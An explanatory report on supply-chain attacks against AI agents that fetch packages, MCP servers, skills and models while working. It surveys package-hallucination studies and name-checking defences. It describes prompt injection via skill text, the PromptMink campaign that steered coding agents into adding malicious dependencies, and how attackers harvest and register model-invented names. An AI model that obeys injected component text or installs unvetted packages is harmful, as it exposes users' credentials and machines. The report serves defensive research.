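# Supply-chain risks when AI agents install packages, tools, skills and models at run time

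## How agents load third-party components while they run

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it run commands, call tools and act over several steps. Coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents. Agents usually need more than the software they started with to finish a task, so they fetch what is missing from the internet. This may be a library that reads a file format, a tool that connects to a database, a set of written instructions or, sometimes, a second AI model. These third-party parts are the agent's components, and the people and machines that produce and deliver them form its software supply chain. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker plants hostile code or text somewhere in that chain for a victim to load.

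Attacks of this kind are much older than agents, and most of the machinery they exploit was built for human developers.

### Registries, packages and versions

Most components come from a registry, a public service that stores packages. A package is a published bundle of code that a program called a package manager can install by name. The package manager pip installs Python packages from the PyPI registry, and the npm command installs JavaScript packages from the npm registry. PyPI (2025) counted more than 130,000 new projects and 3.9 million new files in 2025, far more than any staff could read.

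Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, notes that an email address is enough to publish on PyPI or npm and that neither registry reviews first-time uploads. PyPI now rejects disposable email addresses, which makes accounts slightly harder to create. An unclaimed package name generally goes to whoever registers it first. AI agents can publish packages too. Mario Vuksan of the security company ReversingLabs writes in an opinion piece, *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (2026), that researchers attributed more than 2,000 uploads to RubyGems, the Ruby registry, to OpenAI agents in May 2026. RubyGems removed over 500 of them as malicious. OpenAI says its agents were carrying out benign tasks.

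Installing one package usually installs many, because a package lists other packages it needs, called dependencies, and each of those has its own list. The dependencies of a package's dependencies, and any further down the chain, are called transitive dependencies. Zimmermann and colleagues found that installing an average npm package means implicitly trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers (cited in Bagmar and Saraf, 2026, *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*).

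The same command can also install different code on different days, because the package manager normally takes the newest version that fits the project's stated limits unless the project fixes one. A lockfile prevents this by recording the exact version of every installed package, along with a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint of the file that no longer matches if anyone alters it.

### From the install command to running code

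When an agent runs `pip install` with a package name, pip looks the name up in its index, which is PyPI by default. It picks a version, reads that version's dependencies and repeats the lookup for each of them until the list is complete. Then it downloads and installs the files. It installs whatever package the name resolves to, without checking whether that is the one the user meant.

Whether the package's code runs at this stage depends on its format. A wheel is a ready-made archive that pip only unpacks. A source distribution must first be built, and the build runs code from the package with the permissions of the account that started the install. Veracode's *Python Package Installation Attacks* explains that installing a wheel can still lead to code execution if any package in its dependency tree is a source distribution. pip's *Secure installs* describes options to refuse source distributions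 and to require a known hash for every file, but both are off by default.

Blocking a package's code at install time mostly delays it. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* explains that the code also runs when a program imports the package, and that a package can install a .pth file, whose contents Python executes every time it starts. Attackers used both routes in the spring of 2026. A malicious release of litellm, a library for calling language models, included a .pth file that sent cloud credentials to the attackers' server whenever anyone ran any Python command, even one unrelated to litellm. Six weeks later, two malicious releases of lightning, a library for training models, ran their payload when imported.

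JavaScript packages can carry install scripts, which npm used to run automatically. Since version 12 in July 2026, npm runs a dependency's scripts only if the project explicitly allows them, and by default it no longer fetches dependencies from Git repositories or arbitrary web addresses, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). Bagmar and Saraf's statement, from the same month, that no mainstream package manager treats installation as security-sensitive is therefore too strong today. It was already slightly too strong when they made it, because pnpm, a rival JavaScript package manager, had changed its default in January 2025, as Semgrep's *RIP post/preinstall scripts* records. npm's new default restricts install scripts but not code that runs when a program uses the package.

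### One task, four components

Suppose a user asks an agent to turn a folder of recorded interviews into a searchable archive. The agent decides it needs a Python package to read the audio, a tool to work with the user's files, instructions for formatting transcripts, and a speech-recognition model.

An agent may install a package while it works. For example, the model writes a program that imports an audio library, then runs `pip install` to get it. The model chose the library's name, perhaps from memory, a web page or a project's README file (the introductory notes that accompany most code). If the name belongs to an established project, its maintainers published the code, but if the name was first registered last week, the publisher could be anyone with an email address. Any build code runs during the install and the rest runs on import, both with the agent's permissions. On a laptop,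 this usually means the code can do everything the user can.

For the files, the agent connects an MCP server, a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. Many of these servers are npm packages, and they are usually started with a package runner such as npx, a command that downloads a package and runs it in one step. The official MCP guide shows a configuration that calls npx with the package name of a file-system server but no version number, along with a list of folders and the option `-y`, which confirms the installation in advance.

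Here the package name comes from the configuration, which may have been written by the user, copied from a guide, or generated by the agent. The package in the official example has a prefix that belongs to the protocol's own organisation on npm, so outsiders cannot publish under it. A server with an unprefixed name lacks that protection. The program starts at once and runs under the user's account. A well-behaved server stays within the listed folders, but the list does not confine the process, and a malicious server could read the rest of the disk. The guide also describes an approval dialog before each file operation. The dialog covers actions the model requests through the server's tools, but the server's code is already running when the first dialog appears.

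npx does have a safeguard of its own. It asks before it installs a package that the project lacks, and npm's documentation gives mistyped names as one reason for the question. The same documentation adds that npx assumes the answer is yes when no interactive terminal is attached. Agents often run commands in just that way, with a program rather than a terminal at the other end, so the question may vanish even where nobody wrote `-y`.

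The formatting instructions come as a skill. A skill is a folder containing SKILL.md, a text file that teaches an agent how to do a task. The folder sometimes also contains scripts. Anthropic developed the format and released it as an open standard. According to the Agent Skills site, an agent loads a skill in three stages. At startup, it reads only the name and description of each available skill. When a task matches a description, it reads the whole of that skill's SKILL.md. It then follows the instructions, running the bundled scripts if it needs them.

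The agent may have found this skill by searching a registry and comparing descriptions. In March 2026, ClawHub, the largest public registry of skills, held 48,682 skills from 17,130 authors, and 44.3% of the skills contained executable code (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*). A name often isn't enough to identify a skill, since 58.73% of 1.43 million public skills shared their name with at least one other (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Skills Are Not Islands*).

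Downloading a skill does not execute anything. According to Li and colleagues, the host program does not run a skill's installer automatically, but it does run the commands that the model builds from SKILL.md, with the user's privileges. An attacker can therefore exploit the text itself. If SKILL.md says to install something first, the agent may issue that command as its next step. Skills also depend on other components but have no standard field for declaring them. Jia and colleagues had to piece the dependencies together from metadata, prose and scripts, and found that over 70% of the npm and PyPI packages came in through other skills that a skill reused. Someone who reads only the top-level SKILL.md will not see those packages mentioned.

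Finally, the agent downloads the speech-recognition model from a public hub such as Hugging Face, where account holders upload models under their own names. It chose the model from search results or from a line in the skill. Some model file formats contain only data, but others use pickle, Python's way of saving objects, and loading a pickle file can execute code hidden in it. Vuksan describes models that ReversingLabs found on Hugging Face in early 2025 whose payload opened a reverse shell, a connection that gives an attacker a command line on the victim's machine. Such a payload runs inside the agent's Python process.

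So four components, from perhaps four strangers, now share one user account. The user typed a single sentence and named none of them.

### What differs from a developer installing software

A developer who adds a library also trusts strangers and rarely reads their code, but usually picks the library while designing the program, and colleagues see the new dependency before it ships. An agent picks it at run time, and the code has already run by the time anyone looks at the result. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of programming by telling an AI system what one wants, lists choosing dependencies among the decisions that agents now make with limited human oversight. Bagmar and Saraf point out that people used to catch some attacks in the short pause before pressing Enter, when they might notice an odd address or a misspelled name.

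A permission prompt could restore that pause, but people usually click through it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions begin with prompts switched off. The company also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt, without warning, showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, and the share fell to about 5% after fifty or more earlier prompts. The 97% figure comes from real use, but the testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless.

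Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most plans have not shown these prompts by default. A classifier reviews each action instead, and it blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It is unclear how well that figure applies to supply-chain attacks. The classifier targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and a command that installs a plausible-looking package seems to be none of these.

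The component's text is also a risk. A developer can ignore a strange sentence in a README, but an agent reads it in the same stream of text as the user's instructions and may obey it, a failure known as prompt injection. Text from skills reaches the model especially early. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* explains that the agent loads the name and description of every installed skill into its system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of each session. A hostile component can therefore do damage without any executable code, and a scanner that inspects only code will miss such a component.

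Access to credentials makes a hostile component more dangerous. Developers' machines have always held passwords and access keys, which the litellm payload targeted. Agents need many of the same keys to be useful, and often keep them where any process they start can read them. For example, one sample configuration in the Model Context Protocol guide gives an MCP server the key to a search service as an environment variable, a named value that a program receives when it starts. Hostile code can steal such a key, and hostile text can get the agent to use it in a request that looks to the service like the user's own.

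### Typosquatting, dependency confusion and slopsquatting

A package manager needs only a name to fetch a package, so much of an attacker's work is controlling a name that someone will request. Security researchers distinguish three techniques by how the request reaches the attacker's package.

Typosquatting is registering a name that differs slightly from a real component's name, in the hope that somebody mistypes. Bagmar and Saraf cite an experiment by Tschacher in which such packages were installed 45,334 times in two weeks. Honest confusion over names is just as common. Python programmers write `sklearn` to import the library scikit-learn, but on PyPI that name belongs to a harmless, deprecated stub, which was still downloaded about 1.7 million times in one month of 2026. An agent can request a typosquatted package by copying a misspelling from a file it reads.

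In a dependency confusion attack, an attacker learns the name of a private package on a company's internal registry and publishes a public package with the same name and a higher version number. An installer that checks both registries may then choose the public package, even though the name was spelled correctly. Alex Birsan disclosed the technique in February 2021 after using it to run code inside Apple, Microsoft and dozens of other companies, which earned him more than $130,000 in rewards. Many Python cases result from pip's `--extra-index-url` option, which makes pip search the public and private registries together and install the highest version it finds (Willison, 2021).

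Slopsquatting is registering a package name that language models invent, so that whoever follows the model installs the attacker's package. It depends on package hallucination, in which a model refers to a package that does not exist. Churilov found this in 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions by five 2026 models. An attacker can ask a model coding questions, note which packages in the answers are missing from the registry, and register them. The term dates from April 2025. Gooding (2025), in *The Rise of Slopsquatting*, credits Seth Larson, the Python Software Foundation's developer-in-residence, with coining it, and Andrew Nesbitt, who created the package-tracking service Ecosyste.ms, with spreading it. Nesbitt called it "the AI brother of typosquatting" in a definition that Willison (2025) quoted that month. Early descriptions assumed that a developer would copy the model's suggestion into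 a terminal. With an agent, the model that invents the name also runs the install, so the attack doesn't require fooling a person.

### Four kinds of failure

Typosquatting and slopsquatting work when an agent requests the wrong name and an attacker has registered it. In dependency confusion, the agent requests the right name, but the installer fetches it from the wrong registry. Checking the name does not prevent this, so the installer must be configured with the correct source for each private package. Loading a component can go wrong in other ways too, and these need different defences.

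The agent may instead make a steered choice, in which it correctly names a real component but chooses it because of an attacker's influence. Vuksan's example is PromptMink, a campaign that ReversingLabs ties to a North Korean group. The attackers wrote package documentation to convince AI coding assistants rather than people. In one case, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus added a malicious dependency to a cryptocurrency trading project, and checking the spelling of its name would not have prevented this.

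A component can also be malicious from the start, regardless of how the agent found it. Examples include the booby-trapped models on Hugging Face and some skills on public registries. For skills, *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) distinguishes poisoning before publication from adversarial instructions inside SKILL.md, which the model may treat as trusted context. Defending against either requires examining the component itself, both its text and its code.

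The agent is hardest to blame when a good component turns malicious. litellm and lightning were genuine, popular projects until somebody published a malicious release. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) singles out the case in which a trusted dependency turns malicious in a minor version upgrade, which many projects accept without review. The malicious code may also be in one of the component's own dependencies. In the attack on Axios, a JavaScript package, Axios's own code stayed clean and the payload ran from the install script of a new dependency. An agent that requested Axios had the correct package name and a sensible reason for choosing it.

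These failures can combine. In PromptMink, the agent was steered towards a package that was malicious from the start. In slopsquatting, the agent gets a package's name wrong and installs a malicious package registered under the wrong name. A control can therefore work as designed and still let an attack through. Checking that a package exists stops an invented name only until an attacker registers it. A lockfile keeps out later poisoned updates, but if the agent's first choice was malicious, the lockfile will reinstall that same package, with a matching hash, on every machine that uses the project.

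## How often agents ask for packages that do not exist

Slopsquatting works only if models invent package names and somebody registers them. Researchers have counted invented names several times since 2024, mostly by asking a model on its own one coding question at a time. Counts from working agents are fewer and less precise. Churilov's check of who registers the names dates from November 2026.

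### How researchers measure the rate

The studies all use basically the same procedure. Researchers give a model a large set of coding questions and look up each package name from its answers in the registry. A name counts as hallucinated if it isn't there.

The measured rate of nonexistent packages can vary greatly with the details of the test procedure. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) reports 5.76% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 4.05% for GPT-4. Earlier tests by Bar Lanyado, which the paper cites, found 24.2% and 22.2%.

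How often models invent package names depends partly on the prompts. Spracklen and colleagues took half of their prompts from popular questions on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. For the other half, they used a language model to turn descriptions of popular packages into requests for code. In their 2024 results, nearly every model invented more names in response to the Stack Overflow questions. When Churilov reused the same prompts in 2026, all five models tested invented more names in response to the model-written requests.

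Package names can be hard to extract from a model's answer. An install command names a package directly, but only 7% of the answers that Spracklen and colleagues collected contained one. Most code has only import statements, which name modules, and a module's name often differs from its package's (`sklearn` comes from the package `scikit-learn`). Spracklen and colleagues therefore gave each model its own code and asked which packages the code needed to run, then gave the model the original question and asked which packages would help. Churilov read names directly from install commands and import statements, and used a table of about 1,157 common import names to match modules to packages.

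Checking names against a registry can overcount or undercount invented packages. If the package list predates the test, packages published in between are counted as invented. Modules that come with Python, such as `os` and `math`, can also be miscounted because they are not on PyPI. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* that counting such modules as hallucinations raised Python rates by up to 9.4 percentage points. Churilov looked for the same error and found no cases. An invented name that an attacker has already registered passes as a real package, so the count misses the most dangerous names.

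The rate can also be stated as a share of package mentions or as a share of responses. Suppose a model gives 100 answers that mention 120 packages in total, and six of those mentions, spread over three answers, are invented. The rate is then 5% of package mentions but 3% of responses. The share of mentions is a better estimate of the risk when an agent installs one package, and the share of responses is closer to the risk of one task. A model that often declines to answer will have a low share of responses even if it is no better at naming packages correctly.

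### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen and colleagues presented their study at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025, but it covers models from 2024 or earlier, so its rates are out of date. They tested 16 models, three from OpenAI and 13 that anyone could download, and generated 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript.

The models mentioned packages 2.23 million times, and 440,445 of those mentions (19.7%) were of packages that did not exist, with 205,474 distinct names among them. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59% on Python, and CodeLlama 7B the highest, 35.71% on JavaScript. The commercial average comes from three models from one company, so it is weak evidence of how other companies' models behaved at the time.

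Invented package names matter most in install commands, because agents run those commands. GPT-4 Turbo invented 3.77% of the names in its `pip install` commands, about the same as its overall Python rate. In `npm install` commands it invented 8.92%, more than double its overall JavaScript rate, although that figure comes from only 930 names.

An attacker also needs the model to invent the same name again for the next user. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each of them ten more times. The name came back every time in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. An attacker can therefore repeat a prompt a few times to see which names are likely to recur. The names were less consistent across models, and 81% of them were each invented by only one model.

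Most of the invented names were not misspellings. Only 13.4% of the Python names were within two characters of a real package name, and 48.6% differed from the nearest one by six characters or more. A filter built to catch typosquatting would therefore miss most of them. Some of the Python names (8.7%) belonged to real JavaScript packages that existed on npm but not on PyPI.

### Churilov's replication on 2026 models

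In April 2026 Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models and collected 199,840 responses, one per prompt from each model. In November Churilov checked every name again, this time against the live registries, and published a fourth version of the paper, whose numbers replace all earlier ones. A name counted as missing only if two different lookup methods both failed to find it, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. Churilov also compared each package's creation date with the time of the answer, so a name that somebody registered afterwards still counts as a hallucination.

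| Model | Share of mentions | Share of responses | Python mentions | JavaScript mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 4.38% | 2.04% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 5.13% | 1.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 5.64% | 2.74% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 5.51% | 2.93% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 5.95% | 2.67% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest share of mentions and the lowest share of responses. It returned no usable code for 31.51% of the prompts, possibly because Churilov ran it at its minimal reasoning setting to save money. The differences in the share of mentions among Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-5.4-mini are not statistically significant.

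Churilov concludes that the leading models of 2026 invent package names about as often as the best commercial models of 2024. This seems broadly right, but the match is less exact than the decimals suggest. The 3.59% used as the 2024 benchmark is GPT-4 Turbo's rate for Python alone, and the best Python rate in 2026 is 4.38%. The two studies also extracted names differently. The clearest change is in the open models. In 2024 even the best open model invented 13.63% of its Python package names, whereas DeepSeek V3.2, the only one of the five 2026 models with downloadable weights, falls in the middle of its group.

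All five models invented package names more often for Python than for JavaScript, by 2.34 to 3.47 percentage points. In 2024, the rate was higher for JavaScript. Churilov suspects that Python's less uniform naming gives models more ways to build a plausible wrong name, but did not test this. Part of the gap may also come from the measurement, because any import name missing from the table of 1,157 still counts as invented.

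### Names that every model invents

The five models invented 2,282 distinct package names between them, 1,746 for PyPI and 536 for npm. All five invented 104 of these names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. Those 104 are under 5% of the names but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented packages, or 42%. An attacker who registers one of them can reach users of models from four AI companies.

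These shared names look more like typing errors than the 2024 names did. Just over half of them (54) are one character away from a registered package. Churilov suggests that many come from tutorials and forum posts that call a package by an informal name and then end up in every company's training data.

Outsiders can register only some of these names. In April 2026 Churilov sent an earlier, longer list to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a supply-chain security company. Socket found that outsiders could register 12 of the 18 npm names. Of the other six, four use a prefix that belongs to the Ember project, one was already a package, and npm held the last as a security placeholder. PyPI's team replied that its rules would allow 41 of the Python names to be registered, but did not list them. The Python list has changed since then, and Churilov does not say how many of the current 88 names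 can be registered.

### Why the earlier figures were wrong

The first three versions of Churilov's paper gave rates of 4.62% to 6.10% and 127 shared names. Both were too high.

The largest error was confusing import names with package names. A correct import statement for a real package counted as a hallucination if the package had a different name. The earlier versions also used package lists from 2025, so packages published between then and the test looked invented. A smaller number of the "names" were strings that no registry would accept, such as those containing spaces. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the corrections reduced invented mentions from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 removed, 189 were import names, 51 were names of packages that already existed and 44 were invalid.

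The figure of 127 was also a miscount. The stored data contain 139 shared names by the paper's earlier definition. Of these, 26 were correct import statements, five belonged to existing packages and one was an extraction error. Churilov could not determine the status of another three, which leaves 104. When Churilov applies the old method to the stored data, it gives 4.61% to 6.08%, which does not exactly match the old percentages.

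### Whether anyone registers the names

An invented name does no harm while it is unregistered, because the install fails. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names (1.1%).

A mistake also let Churilov test whether publishing such names leads attackers to them. On 30 April 2026, one day after the confidential disclosure to PyPI and Socket, the full list of shared names went into a public code repository. It stayed there until 7 November, and somebody else's copy is still online. Before checking any registry, Churilov wrote down a plan for comparing the published names with similar unpublished ones, which exactly four of the five models invent.

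In the main comparison, people had registered none of the 87 published names and two of the 101 unpublished ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a registration rate 6.9 percentage points lower for published names to one 2.5 points higher. Across all the data, the rates were almost equal, with one of 104 published names registered (1.0%) and 24 of 2,178 unpublished ones (1.1%).

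This is weak evidence that publication is safe. Churilov calculates that groups of this size could reliably reveal an effect only if publication raised registrations from 1% to about 10.5%. The list may also have had little exposure, since people downloaded the archived copy only 20 times, and nobody knows whether any of them was an attacker. A list that circulated widely could have a different effect.

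It is unclear how many of the 25 registrations were attacks. One package carried malware, and npm removed it. One was an empty placeholder whose publisher described it as a name reservation, and another contained only a manifest file. The other 22 contain files that Churilov did not open. Some may belong to researchers or defenders who wanted to keep attackers from taking the names, and others to developers who chose the name by coincidence.

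The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. Churilov calls these names natural targets for slopsquatting, but that description fits the ten on PyPI better than the 13 on npm. npm had replaced all 13 packages with its own placeholders, and Socket classed names in that state as impossible to exploit. The ten PyPI packages are gone, and Churilov does not report whether somebody else could register their names.

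### Newer models and agents that can search

The models Churilov tested had no tools and could not search the web. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the models may have seen them in training, which would make the measured rates too low. No comparable count seems to exist for the stronger models released since April 2026.

*Harmless Yet Harmful* (Hsu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how often working agents try to install packages that do not exist. The paper studies an attack through skills, but it also tests three agents with a harmless skill as a baseline. Claude Code ran an install command for a nonexistent package in 3.33% of cases, OpenHands in 1.11% and OpenCode in 1.05%. These figures count install commands that the agents actually ran, which most other studies do not measure. The paper does not make clear which model each agent used or whether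 it could search. Unless otherwise stated, its experiments use Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older open model. In a separate test without an agent, OpenAI's GPT-5 invented a package in 1.28% of its responses.

Search helps, but it is uncertain how much. In *Slopsquatting*, a 2025 report for the security company Trend Micro, Park gave 100 web-development tasks to a set of models, then ran the ten worst tasks by hand on Claude Code, Codex and the code editor Cursor. The agents invented roughly half as many names as the models did on their own. Cursor did best but still let some invented names through, even though Park had connected it to three MCP servers, including one for current documentation and one for web search.

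Ten tasks are too few to give a reliable rate, and these tasks were unusual. Park's prompts required the newest libraries available, and several included invented library names. In one task, Codex listed five packages, four of which were not on PyPI. It had taken all four names from the request without noticing that the request rested on a false premise.

Models seem to be bad at noticing when a request names a package that does not exist. In one test in *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a user mentions a deadline and asks to use a nonexistent npm package, and 16 of the 17 models went along with it. DeepSeek V3.2 supplied an install command, a usage example and even a security tip. MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest hallucination rate in the study, did no better than the others in a second case, describing another nonexistent package as a Microsoft product. Agents often get package names from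 READMEs, skills and error messages, so this kind of failure may matter more for them than names the model makes up unprompted. Churilov's rates do not measure it, because the prompts behind them describe ordinary programming tasks.

An agent can also invent a package when trying to fix a runtime error. In another of Park's tests, OpenAI's Deep Research wrote a web application that crashed when Park ran it, then recommended fixing the error by installing a package that did not exist. The install failed, which revealed the mistake. If an attacker had registered the name, the install would have succeeded, and the agent would have had less reason to suspect anything.

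### Small models that run locally

Many organisations run small open models on their own machines, often to save money or keep code private. These models invent far more package names than the leading models do.

Djire and colleagues tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 4,000 prompts in Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. After they corrected for standard-library modules, the share of package mentions where the package did not exist ranged from 16.1% for Mistral 7B to 47.9% for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. In each model family tested at two sizes, the larger version's rate was 18 to 20 percentage points lower. Rates also varied by programming language. Mistral's was 7.6% for JavaScript but 24.9% for Ruby, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B's was 63.1% for Rust.

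These rates are not directly comparable with Churilov's. Djire and colleagues asked the models to list useful packages, which tends to produce longer lists than asking for code, and long lists contained more invented packages. Averaging the rate over prompts, so that long lists carry no extra weight, lowers the small Qwen model's Rust figure from 63.1% to 39.8%. The models also belong to older generations, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A newer small model may do better, but it is worth measuring its rate before letting it install packages.

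The type of task also matters. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) gave 300 handwritten Python requests to Llama 3.1 8B and let it try again when their detector flagged a package. On routine data-engineering tasks, the model always produced an answer that passed the detector. On prompts written to lure it into inventing something, it failed to do so 73.3% of the time.

Raj and Sahu also report that half of the 179 flagged names already existed on PyPI, and they describe these as squatted names or low-quality lookalikes. That overstates the problem, because at least 54 of the 90 flags in this group are for the import names of well-known projects, including 36 for `pil` (the package is called Pillow). Many of them therefore probably come from correct import statements. The same confusion between import names and package names spoiled Churilov's earlier figures. An agent that passed such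 a name to `pip install` would still be making an error.

### From a day's installs to an expected number of dangerous ones

None of these percentages is the chance of an attack. To estimate that chance from them, suppose an organisation's agents run 10,000 package installs a day.

Most of those installs will repeat a choice already recorded in the project. A model can invent a package name only when it adds a new package. In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2025) examined 26,760 pull requests (proposed code changes) written by agents. Of these, 29.5% imported a library, but only 1.3% added a new dependency, which is about one in 23 of those that imported a library. The example rounds this to 5%.

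| Step | Assumption | Number per day |
|---|---|---|
| Installs | Chosen for the example | 10,000 |
| Installs with a new name | 5%, based on Twist and Zhang | 500 |
| Names that the model invented | 4% of mentions, within Churilov's range | 20 |
| Invented names that somebody has registered | 25 of 2,282, after six months | 0.22 |
| Registered names that carry malware | Between 1 and 23 of the 25 | 0.009 to 0.20 |

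The result is about 3 to 74 malicious installs a year. The lower figure counts only the package known to contain malware. The higher figure adds all 22 packages that Churilov did not open, and is almost certainly too pessimistic. Both figures assume that agents are as error-prone as bare models and that malicious packages stay online, although registries do remove them. Both would halve if search halved the number of invented names.

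The 5% figure is the shakiest assumption. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) draws on a related dataset and counts 37,574 dependencies that agents introduced in 33,596 pull requests, which is more than one per request. That count includes version updates, which probably explain some of the gap. Neither study covers packages that an agent installs for a quick job and never records. If agents chose every package afresh, all the later numbers in the table would be twenty times higher.

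The calculation also assumes that registrations are spread evenly across common and rare names, but an attacker would pick the common ones. In Churilov's data, an average shared name accounts for 26 of the 6,363 mentions of invented names. If an attacker put malware under one such name and it stayed online, the agents in this example would install it about 30 times a year (20 × 26 ÷ 6,363 × 365). That is roughly ten times the lower estimate, even though the number of registered names would rise only from 25 to 26.

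## Checking a package name before it is installed

The program around a model can check a package name after the model writes it and before the installer fetches the package. The table lists the checks from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to verify | Some invented names | Names the model repeats when asked again | Extra model calls |
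| Look the name up in the registry | Unregistered names | Any name an attacker has registered | One web request |
| Compare it with popular names | Near-misspellings of popular packages | Names that resemble nothing popular | Milliseconds, plus false alarms |
| Examine age, downloads and publisher | Many new or anonymous packages | Patient attackers and faked metadata | Seconds per package, plus human review |
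| Allow only approved packages | Everything nobody has approved | Approved packages that turn malicious | Staff time and delays |

### Asking the model

The simplest check is to ask the model whether the packages in its answer exist, and to have it rewrite the answer if they don't. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five open models of 6.7 to 8 billion parameters. The share of recommended packages that did not exist fell by 10% to 40%, depending on the model. For DeepSeek-Coder, it fell only from 8.39% to 7.55%.

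A second model may make the same mistakes, especially if it is closely related to the first. When Llama 3.1 8B failed a task even after a retry, Raj and Sahu passed it to the larger Llama 3.3 70B, which failed 71 of 85 such tasks. Some of these shared failures occurred because their detector also flagged correct import names.

### Looking the name up

An existence check queries the registry for a package with the given name. This adds little when an agent installs the package immediately, because pip and npm already fail if the name is unregistered. It is more useful when the agent writes the name into a file for later use, such as a README, a skill or a list of dependencies, because somebody could register the name in the meantime.

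A check that a package name exists in the registry will pass once an attacker has registered that name. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026) point out in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* that ordinary tests do not reveal this weakness. Researchers usually count a name as invented if the registry lacks it, so an existence check gets a perfect score by definition.

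On 17 October 2025, somebody added 47 model-generated skills to a public GitHub repository in a single commit, apparently without reviewing them. At least two of the skills contained instructions to run `npx react-codeshift`, but no package of that name existed. The name seems to blend two real tools for rewriting code, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced the command to 237 repositories, nearly all direct forks of the first. One user had copied it into more than 30 repositories, and somebody had translated the skill into Japanese with the command intact.

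Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, registered the name on 14 January 2026 and published an empty package under it. An existence check would have rejected the command the day before and accepted it the day after, although the skills had not changed. An attacker could have registered the name just as easily.

In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen recommends running commands like this one with `--no-install`, which makes npx fail if the package is not already installed. The agent then has to install its tools in a separate step, where stronger checks can apply.

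### What the download counts prove

npm counted about 74 downloads of `react-codeshift` on the first day and then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the next five. Eriksen attributes the first day to mirrors and security scanners, which usually download a new release 60 to 100 times, and the later downloads to agents following the skills.

The later downloads show that something was still requesting the package, but not that it was an agent. A person copying the command, an automated build or a slow scanner would look the same in npm's count. Eriksen says that unused packages normally get no downloads after the first day, but he did not publish a control package alongside this one, and there were only 12 downloads in five days. The count may also understate how often the package was run, because npx keeps a copy of what it downloads and can run it again without another request.

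An earlier test by Bar Lanyado drew far more traffic. Lanyado found that models recommended installing `huggingface-cli` from PyPI, uploaded an empty package under that name and reported more than 30,000 downloads in three months. The install command also appeared in the README of an Alibaba project. Scanners cannot account for that many downloads, but some may have come from people who guessed the wrong package name without a model's help. That is an easy mistake to make because `huggingface-cli` is a real command that comes with the package `huggingface_hub`.

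Human error alone can lead to many downloads of wrongly named packages. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Eriksen claimed 128 unregistered npm names that appeared in documentation or scripts. They received 121,539 downloads. The most popular, `openapi-generator-cli`, had 48,356. The real package is `@openapitools/openapi-generator-cli`. An agent can copy a wrong name from a README whether a model or a person made the original mistake, so the difference hardly matters to a defender.

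### Comparing the name with popular packages

According to Hillah and colleagues, Nikolai Tschacher's 2016 field experiment was the first to measure typosquatting across PyPI, npm and RubyGems.

The first academic defences compared package names by edit distance, the number of characters one must add, remove or change to turn one name into another. The typosquat `colourama` is one edit from the real package `colorama`. A detector might warn about any little-used package within two edits of a popular one.

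An edit-distance check catches only some of the names that models invent, because many are not close misspellings of existing package names. For example, `react-codeshift` is five edits from `react-codemod` and six from `jscodeshift`, so a check with a two-edit limit would miss it.

Edit distance also causes false alarms, because many legitimate packages have similar names. In *ConfuGuard*, Jiang, Çakar and colleagues (2025) manually checked 601 packages that Typomind, an older name-based detector, had flagged but that contained no known malware. They judged that 464 were harmless and 137 were probably placed for a later attack.

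### Examining age, downloads and publisher

ConfuGuard is designed to reduce these false alarms by also using metadata, the information a registry holds about a package. On PyPI and npm, it treats packages with at least 5,000 downloads a week as likely targets for imitation. It then compares each less popular package with them, looking for names within two edits or with a similar meaning. It compares meanings using embeddings, lists of numbers that place related names close together, so it can connect `bzip` with `bz2file`.

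Metadata rules then give each suspicious package a risk score. The score is lower if the package has a clear description, regular updates or a maintainer in common with the popular package, and higher if its description nearly copies the popular package's. A language model applies the rules that involve reading text, and the score is a weighted sum of the results from all the rules.

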